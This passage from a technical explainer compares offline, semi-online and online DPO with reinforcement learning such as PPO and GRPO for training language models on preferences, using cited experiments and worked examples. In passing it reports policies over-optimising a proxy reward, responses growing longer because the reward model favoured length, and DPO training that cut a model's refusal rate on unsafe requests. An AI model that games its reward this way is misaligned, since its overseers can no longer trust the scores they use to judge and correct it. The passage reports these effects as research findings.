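Offline training teaches a policy to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, so the gap might arise because the policy does this less accurately than the proxy. Tang and colleagues used a policy as a classifier by treating the response with the higher log-ratio as the preferred one.

The proxy was more accurate than the offline policies. It agreed with the golden model on about 70–90% of its training pairs, depending on the dataset, while the policies peaked at about 70%. It was also generally better on the new pairs from the online run, although its accuracy declined as the responses moved away from its training data, which may partly explain why online training eventually over-optimises. The researchers suspect that the proxy has an easier task, because it takes both responses as input and outputs a single number,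 whereas a policy has to encode its preference in the probabilities of two whole texts.

But the online policies wrote better responses even though they classified the stored pairs less accurately. Their accuracy stayed slightly below 50%, while the offline policies reached 60–70%. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy had little relation to win rate. Each accuracy curve comes from a single run, but the difference between the two kinds of policy is large.

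Online policies classify badly because their training data keeps changing. Once the policy learns to separate one batch of its own responses, it starts to write different ones, and the loss doesn't reward it for still ranking the old ones correctly. No policy, online or offline, ranked its own new responses significantly better than chance. If the golden model's preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, a perfectly trained policy would rank them all correctly, so every policy in the study was probably far from the theoretical optimum.

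*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found a similar split using a stricter test, in which the policy must give the winner a higher probability than the loser, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Most of the published chat models it tested passed on fewer than 60% of pairs. In its DPO runs, when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

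DPO can reduce the loss on such a pair considerably without correcting the ranking. If the reference model gives the loser a log-probability $c$ higher than the winner's, the winner becomes the likelier response only once the loss falls below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, that threshold is 0.313, less than half the starting loss of 0.693.

The same study tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO training. Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first, but as the model moved further from its starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the drop in win rate.

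### Winning responses become less likely

Tang and colleagues also measured how likely each policy was to generate the winning responses from the stored pairs. The likelihood fell in every experiment, and it fell most in offline training, the only kind that used those responses.

The loss allows this because, as with the beach summaries, only the margin between the two responses matters. Suppose the reference model gives the winner and the loser a 20% chance each, and training changes the probabilities as follows:

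| | Winner | Loser | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| After training | 10% | 1% | 89% |

The winner is half as likely as before, and the loser is a twentieth as likely. Their log-ratios are −0.69 and −3.00, so the gap between them has grown from 0 to 2.30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss drops from 25 to 7.3 and the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.585. The policy now ranks the pair correctly as a classifier, but it generates the winner less often, and 29 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared.

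Both losses would be the same if the winner had risen to 36.4%, the loser had fallen to 3.6% and the other responses had stayed at 60%. Training on the stored pair doesn't favour either outcome. In the first situation, an online policy would sample mostly from the other responses, which hold 89% of the probability, and the proxy would then score those samples.

Some of the fall is simple arithmetic. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) starts from the average log-ratio of responses drawn from the reference model:

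$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

The average log-ratio over samples from the reference model is zero before training and cannot rise above zero. Developers often first fine-tune the model on the winning responses, which makes those responses resemble samples from the reference model, so their likelihood should fall on average. In tests without the fine-tuning step, the winners' log-ratios stayed above zero. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on both responses in each pair, so the argument implies only that the average over winners and losers should fall. That could have happened through the losers alone, but the winners' likelihood fell too.

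*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses also drop sharply on held-out data. It attributes much of this drop to pairs whose two responses are similar in meaning. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single DPO update makes a response more likely only if the response wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. For example, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons will become less likely if those rewards predict 70%.

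Whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability does harm depends on which answers gain probability instead. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall "likelihood displacement" and study its simplest case, training a model with DPO on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, which was harmless because variants such as "yes" gained instead. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and its opposite, "Yes", was among the words that gained most.

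They attribute this to similar answers having similar internal representations. The update moves the model in the direction that separates "No" from "Never". Because the two words share most of their meaning, that direction may have little to do with "No" and may point towards an unrelated or opposite word. The researchers saw the same effect with IPO.

It also affected a realistic task. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

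Tang and colleagues' offline policies improved on the SFT baseline before they over-optimised, so offline training can help even when likelihoods fall. But it improves what the policy writes indirectly. The loss trains the policy on how two existing responses should compare, and the quality of new responses depends on how that training generalises.

### A loss that only pushes up

If the trouble comes from pushing losing responses down, a loss that never does so might close the gap. Tang and colleagues tried "best-of-2", which discards the loser and fine-tunes the policy on the winner:

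$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Bo2}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Online training still performed better on two datasets. On Chat Arena, the offline version was about as good as the online one, and slightly better at high KL divergence. Imitating the better of two stored answers may be enough on this dataset.

Surprisingly, the shuffled data matched online training with best-of-2 over the range of KL divergence that the runs covered, though it had mostly failed to help with IPO. Coverage therefore explains the gap much better for best-of-2 than for IPO. A likely reason is that best-of-2 only imitates the better response, which is useful at any point in training. IPO also makes the worse response less likely, which helps mainly if the current policy might otherwise have written it, and with shuffled data it often would not have.

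This result complicates the paper's emphasis on on-policy sampling. The order of the data mattered when combined with a contrastive loss, the kind DPO, IPO and SLiC use. However, best-of-2 teaches the policy to imitate the winner even when both responses are bad.

### Larger policies

Tang and colleagues then tested the remaining possibility, that 770-million-parameter policies are too small to learn well offline. They repeated the runs with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, still using the 770-million-parameter proxy. For each size, they compared the methods near their best, at the 90th percentile of win rates across all runs and settings.

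On two of the three datasets in this test, the gap between online training and shuffled online data narrowed considerably as the policy grew. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed too, but much more slowly. On Chat Arena, the two were already similar at 3 billion parameters. Larger policies seem better able to learn from responses that are out of order, so coverage would explain more of the remaining gap.

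The trend is hard to extend to larger models. To save computation, the larger policies were trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps. The proxy was up to 14 times smaller than the policies, and a larger one would probably have improved the online results. The study also used only T5, an older Google model family, and current models are far larger and more capable than its 11-billion-parameter version.

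### What the simulation leaves out

The golden model makes a controlled experiment possible, but it always labels a given pair the same way, whereas people often disagree. The design also assumes that the labels capture what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that real labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to meet their wishes, and a policy can over-optimise for that error as well.

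The proxy and the golden model also belong to the same family, and Gao and colleagues caution that simulated results may not carry over to real use if reward models make correlated errors. A large T5's preferences may be easier to predict with a small T5 than people's preferences are. This could favour online training, which depends on the proxy's predictions for unfamiliar responses, though the offline policies were T5 models trained on the same labels.

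The researchers also did not match the methods on computation. The 2,048 evaluation prompts came from the training set. Both policies and the proxy had already trained on prompts from that set, so the gap could be wider or narrower on new prompts.

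## How fresh must the samples be, and is reinforcement learning needed?

Tang and colleagues compared a policy that learns from stored pairs with one that generates new pairs for every update. Semi-online training falls between these extremes, depending on the number of updates between refreshes, $s$, which is 1 in online training and infinite in offline training. Responses are fully on-policy just after a refresh and $s-1$ updates old just before the next one, so their average age is $(s-1)/2$ updates, or 4.5 when $s = 10$ and 49.5 when $s = 100$.

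Refreshing the samples at fairly short intervals seems to keep most of the benefit of online training. With fresh samples, DPO usually does about as well as reinforcement learning, though programming may be an exception.

### Llama 3.1 at several refresh intervals

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports the most direct test. Researchers at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two tasks. The first was mathematics, where a program checked each final answer against the known answer. For DPO, the researchers paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and skipped the problem if the responses were all correct or all incorrect. Offline DPO used the same checker, but the starting model wrote all the responses before training began.

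| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO raised accuracy on Math500 by 6.3 points, while DPO with samples refreshed every 100 updates raised it by 11.5. The four methods with fresh or fairly fresh samples are within 1.7 points of each other, too close to rank given standard errors of over a point. Those errors come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, so they don't include variation between training runs.

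In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO updated both the reference model and the copy that generates responses, while offline DPO kept the reference model fixed. Some of the gain could therefore come from a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model. GRPO did as well with a fixed reference model, but its KL penalty was weighted a hundredth as heavily.

The second task, instruction following, is a cleaner comparison because every DPO run used a fixed reference model and the same settings. The prompts were 1,000 real user requests to ChatGPT. A fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst responses to each prompt. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates and Arena-Hard scores from two judges.

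| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

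With GPT-4o as the AlpacaEval judge, online DPO scored 23.4 points higher than offline DPO, and refreshing every ten updates ($s = 10$) achieved 21.7 points of that gain. The Meta researchers conclude that semi-online and online DPO perform similarly, which fits three of the four columns. In the last column, $s = 10$ achieved only 4.8 points of a 12.2-point gain, while $s = 5$ achieved nearly all of it.

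In these runs, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, the gain over offline DPO came without any person or AI annotator assessing the new responses.

### When training becomes unstable

The researchers also tried $s = 100$ for instruction-following but found it too unstable, although the same interval had worked well in mathematics. The amount of data may help explain the difference. Instruction-following had 1,000 prompts and used 32 per update, so training would go over every prompt about three times between refreshes. In mathematics, 100 updates used 6,400 of roughly 250,000 problems.

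The optimiser settings also differed. Adam, the standard optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, epsilon. If epsilon is tiny, even a small, noisy gradient can produce a full-sized update. The researchers found that a larger epsilon made sudden divergence in DPO less common, and they used a much larger one for mathematics than for instruction following. The failure at $s = 100$ may therefore be due more to the instruction-following set-up than to semi-online training in general.

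Response length was another problem. In the online and semi-online instruction-following runs, responses kept growing because the reward model scored long ones higher. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward. In mathematics, by contrast, short answers were more often correct early in training. When the reference model stayed fixed, models trained with online DPO sometimes collapsed into writing extremely short answers and performed worse.

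The policies also became less varied. The researchers tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. In mathematics, entropy fell sharply in every online and semi-online run, including GRPO. It did not fall in the offline DPO measurements, but these used the starting model's stored responses and could have missed a drop. Rewarding entropy did not reliably keep it stable. Entropy fell less in instruction-following, where rewards were on a scale instead of right or wrong.

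For reinforcement learning, the safe interval depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the interval $s$ and the learning rate while training small Llama models. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/s$. If training is just stable at a rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with $s = 8$, it would need a rate of about $1 \times 10^{-6}$ with $s = 32$. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so a developer who lowers the rate and sees the reward climb for longer may only have delayed the collapse.

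### One extra round of labels

A fixed reward model can score responses at every update, but human labellers can't. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked how much a developer would gain from collecting labels just twice. They trained Gemma 2B on TL;DR for about 600 updates and gave every method the same total number of labelled pairs. With two rounds of collection ($s = 300$), the SFT baseline generated the responses for the first half of the pairs, and the partly trained policy generated those for the second half.

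BPO also changes the reference model. Standard online DPO penalises drift from the SFT baseline throughout, whereas BPO penalises drift from whichever version of the policy wrote the current pairs. The win rates are against human-written reference texts:

| Method | Rounds of labels on TL;DR | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | None | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| Offline DPO | 1 | 72.0% | 82.2% |
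| BPO | 2 | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO | Every update | 89.5% | 93.5% |

One extra round added 8 points on TL;DR without extra labels. It isn't clear how much of this came from the fresher pairs, because the reference model also changed. Using fresh pairs at every update with a fixed reference model added only 5 points, and letting the reference model change added another 12. A better fixed reference model did not produce the same improvement.

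A moving reference model also weakens the KL penalty. If it is refreshed at every update, the policy and the reference model are identical whenever the trainer computes a gradient. Both implicit rewards are then zero, so every pair gets the same weight and nothing pulls the policy back towards the SFT baseline. This may be why BPO deteriorated early in training until Xu, Li and colleagues trained five sets of adapter weights together and merged them. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the evaluation would not have detected over-optimisation. The 80.2% is encouraging for developers who use human labellers, but no human judges checked it.

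### Stale samples and the choice of loss

Some systems train on slightly old samples to save time. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much staleness different methods could tolerate on TL;DR. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model judged responses in place of people. The policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates at a time, so $N$ corresponds to $s$. At $N = 64$, it generated new responses only four times in the whole run.

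PPO was the best method at $N = 1$ and nearly as good at $N = 2$, but it got steadily worse as $N$ grew. The stale runs followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence as the fresh ones, but moved along it more slowly. Online DPO's performance declined much less than that of PPO or RLOO, and at $N = 64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

One likely reason is that policy-gradient methods weight old samples by a probability ratio, like the one in PPO's objective, whereas DPO uses no such weights. Huang and colleagues found that with very stale data a few samples get enormous weights and dominate the update. Suppose seven responses have a weight of 0.2 and an eighth has a weight of 6. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then about 1.5 instead of 8. Huang and colleagues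 kept training stable with samples up to 128 updates old by lowering the learning rate whenever the effective sample size dropped and by using a better baseline.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested best-of-2, which fine-tunes on the better of two samples, and found that it was not robust to stale samples. They suggest that DPO is more robust because it contrasts a winner with a loser. This seems at odds with Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which best-of-2 learned well from shuffled data and the contrastive IPO loss mostly did not. The difference may come from the data. Shuffled data includes responses from later, better versions of the policy, which are worth imitating at any time, whereas stale data comes only from earlier versions, so imitating it can hold the policy back.

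Larger policies were less sensitive to old samples. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at $N = 64$ ended close to the best result. A larger reward model made no difference to robustness. Reinforcement learning can also work on old samples. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an algorithm designed for such samples matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming.

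### What waiting costs

In a simple online system, the GPUs that train the policy are idle while others generate responses, and the generating GPUs are then idle during the update. Noukhovitch and colleagues timed both stages in a run of 233 updates that trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with online DPO on eight GPUs. One GPU took 21 seconds to generate a batch, and the other seven took 33 seconds to train on it.

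For a worked example, suppose that judging takes another 3 seconds on the generating GPU. The trainer then needs 24 seconds of new responses for every 33 seconds of training. In semi-online training, the generating GPU can prepare the next batch while the others train, because every batch between two refreshes comes from the same copy of the policy. The trainer only has to wait after each refresh, for the first batch from the new copy. The average time per update is

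$$\max(G + J,\, T) + \frac{\min(G + J,\, T)}{s}$$

where $G$, $J$ and $T$ are the times for generation, judging and training. It is 57 seconds when $s = 1$, 35.4 when $s = 10$ and 33.2 when $s = 100$, so most of the saving comes from the first few steps away from fully online training.

| Training | When the trainer waits | Run time | GPU-hours | Share idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never | 124 minutes | 16.5 | 0% |
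| Semi-online, $s = 10$ | 24 seconds per refresh | 138 minutes | 18.4 | 10% |
| Asynchronous, one batch behind | 24 seconds at the start | 129 minutes | 17.1 | 4% |
| Online | 24 seconds per update | 221 minutes | 29.5 | 44% |

The offline row assumes that all eight GPUs generate the responses and then all eight train, with no loss of efficiency. Every row includes the same 16.5 GPU-hours of useful work, and the rest is idle time. Offline training saves more if suitable pairs already exist, or if the developer reuses one set of pairs for several experiments.

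In the asynchronous row, the policy trains on each batch while the next one is being generated, so its samples are always one update old. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that this did not reduce quality: GPT-4o preferred each chatbot's answers, synchronous and asynchronous, to human-written ones 57.2% of the time. The time saved was smaller than in the example because running both stages together slowed each of them, and an update took 39 seconds instead of 33. On grade-school mathematics, asynchronous training cut the run from 218 minutes to 129 and reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for synchronous training.

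These calculations depend on response length. If generation takes longer than training, the training GPUs are idle for part of every cycle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a single long answer can delay a whole batch when training reasoning models. Training on stale samples is one remedy. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes another, a system that overlaps generation and training while staying strictly on-policy.

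If human judges needed a day to label each batch, labelling for the 233 updates would take 233 days. Collecting the same labels in two large rounds, as in the BPO experiment, would interrupt training only once.

### How much of PPO's advantage comes from sampling?

Early comparisons of reinforcement learning with DPO usually tested PPO, which learns from its own samples, against offline DPO, which doesn't. PPO's better results could therefore come from its sampling, its algorithm or its separate reward model.

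*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) traces PPO's advantage to a flaw already seen in DPO's loss, which allows probability to move to responses that nobody compared. In the paper's example, the only stored pair has A beating B, and the reference model never writes a third response, C. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time still fits the data perfectly. PPO would never learn that policy, because the KL penalty on C would be infinite. Real reference models give every text some probability, so the penalty is finite, but PPO still applies it to whatever the policy starts writing, while offline DPO measures drift only on the stored responses. This is largely an argument about sampling, since an online DPO policy would also write C and a judge could then reject it.

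Their experiments included iterative DPO, which helps to separate the causes. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO to offline DPO by 42% to 30%, and PPO to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%, with ties making up the rest. Iterative DPO cut PPO's lead from 12 points to 8. A reward model that no method trained on scored offline DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so by that measure iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap. Both estimates are rough. Iterative DPO also replaced human labels with a reward model's, which could have helped or hurt, and its samples were still less fresh than PPO's.

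In safety training, offline DPO produced safe responses 71.8% of the time after extra fine-tuning on safe examples. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 99.9%, level with PPO, but the resulting policy was still much less helpful than PPO's.

Programming results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that sampling explains everything. PPO solved 22.4% of competition problems from CodeContests, compared with 15.2% for the SFT baseline, 3.2% for iterative DPO and 0% for offline DPO. Test cases supplied nearly perfect feedback, so poor labels can't be the reason. Iterative DPO also fell below the SFT baseline at all three model sizes on APPS, another set of programming problems. When the model found no correct program for a problem, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so some of the iterative DPO pairs were partly off-policy.

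PPO also needed careful tuning to outperform DPO. On introductory APPS problems, the largest model solved 38.6% after SFT alone, 34.2% with iterative DPO and 18.0% with a basic version of PPO. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found a smaller advantage for PPO when both methods used the same preference data. PPO scored higher by an average of 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on programming and 2.3 on safety, but it tended to score lower on truthfulness, by an average of 2.5 points. However, only PPO used fresh samples in this comparison.

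Reinforcement learning does not consistently outperform DPO when both sample online. In the Meta experiments on Math500, GRPO finished 4.4 points above offline DPO, and online DPO finished 5.0 points above offline DPO. Changing only DPO's samples was enough to close the gap, which suggests that GRPO's algorithm was not responsible for its lead. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, online sampling accounts for 12.2 points of GRPO's 16.1-point lead over offline DPO, leaving GRPO 3.9 points ahead of online DPO. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbot test, online DPO won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers and PPO won 53.0%, although online DPO's responses were 30% longer, which may have helped it. PPO also took 507 minutes to train, compared with 213 for online DPO, partly because of its value function.

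Sampling therefore explains most of reinforcement learning's advantage in mathematics and general chat. A developer who has a reward model and can generate new responses can start with online or semi-online DPO, which is usually cheaper and easier to tune. The evidence for PPO is stronger in programming, but it comes from a comparison with iterative DPO, not fully online DPO.

### Combining the methods

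Developers can use more than one method in training. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a shift towards systems that combine supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning in several stages. Semi-online methods are also used outside experiments. Noukhovitch and colleagues give Llama 3.1 as an example of generating and labelling responses in large batches, and say that Tülu 3, an open model, was trained with their one-step asynchronous method.

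The order of the stages matters even when every stage is online. The Meta researchers trained the same Llama model with online DPO on mathematics, on instructions, or on both:

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Instructions only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Instructions, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then instructions | 33.3 | 78.8 |
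| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on instructions alone lowered the mathematics score below its starting level of 47.4, and training on them last erased the earlier gains in mathematics. Fresh samples improved the skills that the current reward measured but did not preserve the others. Mixing mathematics and instruction prompts in each batch kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and slightly raised the AlpacaEval score.

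## Why would fresh samples or a separate judge help?

Online training usually does better than offline training, even when its labels come from a reward model fitted to the same pairs and so add no new information. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The stored pairs may cover too few of the responses that matter, judging a response may be easier to learn than writing one, or a separate reward model may learn preferences more accurately than a policy can. The evidence supports a role for both the fresh samples and the reward model.

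### When RLHF and DPO should agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies under these conditions:

1. Both fit the Bradley–Terry model to the same pairs.
2. The reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions.
3. Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
4. The network can represent the best possible policies for the DPO loss, with and without its reference model.

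The proof is easiest to follow without the reference model. Suppose the policy that best fits the pairs gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Treated as rewards, these fit the pairs as well as any rewards the policy can express, and by the second condition the reward model can do no better. It therefore learns the same rewards, up to an additive constant. Reinforcement learning, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The result is 50%, 30% and 20% again, the same policy as fitting the pairs directly.

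The result holds however few pairs there are, but it concerns the whole set of optimal policies. If the pairs don't cover some responses, many policies fit the pairs equally well, and the theorem doesn't determine which one each method will find in practice.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, also question a common reading of the original DPO derivation. DPO matches RLHF if its implicit reward is correct for every possible response, but learning from a sample can at best make that reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

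### What the stored pairs leave out

Song and colleagues measure coverage by how much more likely a policy is than the reference model to write any given response. They assume that the reference model wrote the stored pairs. Global coverage requires a single limit for every policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

For text, this limit is enormous. The winning beach summary had a log-probability of −41 under the reference model. A policy that always wrote it would have a ratio of $e^{41}$, or about $6 \times 10^{17}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least that large. Local coverage bounds the same ratio only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference model, so its limit is never larger and may be much smaller.

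The paper proves that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF. To see why local coverage isn't enough for DPO, suppose the reference model writes only responses A and B, and the best policy gives them 60% and 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, consider a DPO policy whose implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.01. Each probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, to 54.3% and 36.2%. If the remaining 9.5% goes to a third response that the reference model never writes, the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. The DPO loss is still the same as for the best policy, because the two errors are equal and leave the margin between A and B exactly right.

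Xu, Fu and colleagues' earlier example of this failure relied on unanimous preferences and let DPO learn badly wrong rewards. In this example, the true rewards are bounded and the learned rewards are almost perfect on the data.

With real language models, the divergence stays finite, and the guarantees differ in size. DPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most proportional to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the data. RLHF's bound uses the local limit instead of the global one, and $\varepsilon_r$ is the reward model's error.

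RLHF earns the better guarantee by limiting its scores and measuring drift on its own responses. If every score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, switching from the reference model to another policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward. A policy that paid more than that in KL penalty would do worse than the reference model, so the optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

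With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. This is loose because even a modest KL divergence allows a very large ratio on individual responses. Song and colleagues have to assume that the local limit is reasonably small. RLHF would also fail in the three-response example if its reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. The theorem shows that RLHF has the safer worst case, but not that it will perform better on a particular dataset.

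To test the role of the KL penalty, Song and colleagues designed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new, unlabelled responses from the policy. On TL;DR, HyPO raised the GPT-4 win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one, averaged over three seeds. KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. Fresh samples can therefore help even if nobody judges their quality, because they show where the policy has drifted.

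HyPO still scored below published PPO results, so drift can't be the full explanation. Swamy and colleagues add that online DPO still beat offline DPO in their own runs, even though both used the same form of regularisation, with no extra penalty on new samples.

Swamy and colleagues summarise *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) as arguing that online methods do better when the learned reward is highest for responses outside the stored pairs, because the policy can move towards those responses and sample them. This works only if the reward model is still accurate on such unfamiliar responses. According to Song and colleagues, the 2024 study also found that on-policy sampling and contrastive losses bring separate benefits and work best together.

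Offline DPO can sometimes reach unfamiliar responses too, because a network's responses share features. Suppose a policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\theta f}$, where $f$ counts the important details in a summary. Three summaries have 0, 1 and 2 such details, and the dataset contains only a comparison in which one detail beats none. Training on that pair raises $\theta$:

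| Summary | In the stored pair? | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No important details | Yes, loser | 33.3% | 9.0% |
| One important detail | Yes, winner | 33.3% | 24.5% |
| Two important details | No | 33.3% | 66.5% |

Both stored summaries become less likely, and the probability moves to a better one that nobody compared. Song and colleagues use a linear model of this kind to argue that falling likelihoods can be a sign of useful generalisation. If readers actually found the third summary cluttered, the same update would make the model worse, and the offline data would not reveal it.

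### Better samples lead to better samples

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the dataset. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study how coverage changes when the policy keeps supplying new pairs.

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of writing a particular very good response to a prompt, and some training raises that chance to 20%. If the policy writes two responses to the prompt, the pair is useful for learning about the good response only if it contains that response exactly once. This happens in $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or 1.98%, of pairs before the training and 32% after it. Getting 400 useful pairs, enough to estimate the response's win rate to within about 5 percentage points, would take roughly 20,000 pairs from the original policy but only 1,250 from the improved one.

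The first batch can be smaller than that. With 1,000 pairs, about 20 would compare the good response with something else. That is too few to measure its quality precisely, but often that is enough to see that it tends to win and to make it more likely in the next batch.

Kim and colleagues define coverage through the features that determine a response's reward. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance of those features over the responses that $\pi$ writes. The coverage of the target policy $\pi^*$ by a sampling policy $\pi$ is the smallest number $C$ for which

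$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)$$

where $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds for every combination of features. A large $C$ means that the sampling policy rarely produces the contrasts that matter under the target. If the only feature is whether the response is the good one, then $V = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability. With 1% under the sampling policy and 20% under the target, $C = 0.16/0.0099 \approx 16$, which is also the saving in pairs above. In the paper's bounds, $C$ is the worst such value for any sampling policy within distance $R$ of the target, measured in the policy's parameters.

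Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable distance between the learned parameters and the target's. In the worst case, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the numbers of labelled pairs needed are

$$n_{\mathrm{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{online}} \lesssim \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The part of the online bound that depends on coverage grows as $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is 2.3, while the offline factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 100. Comparing only these factors overstates the total saving, because the online bound also includes an $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term for reaching the required precision. With $R = 5$ and $C = 10{,}000$, the full expressions give about 39,000 pairs online and 1,000,000 offline. With $C = 100$, they give 2,500 and 10,000. Online training therefore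 saves more pairs when the initial coverage is worse.

These bounds apply to a simplified policy that is linear in its features. They also assume an exact preference oracle, meaning that every label, including those on new responses, comes from people's true preference probabilities. If the labels come from another source, the policy converges to that source's preferences instead. The theorem could therefore explain why a reliable live annotator helps, but it can't by itself explain the gain from a fixed reward model, whose labels on new responses are estimates based on the old pairs.

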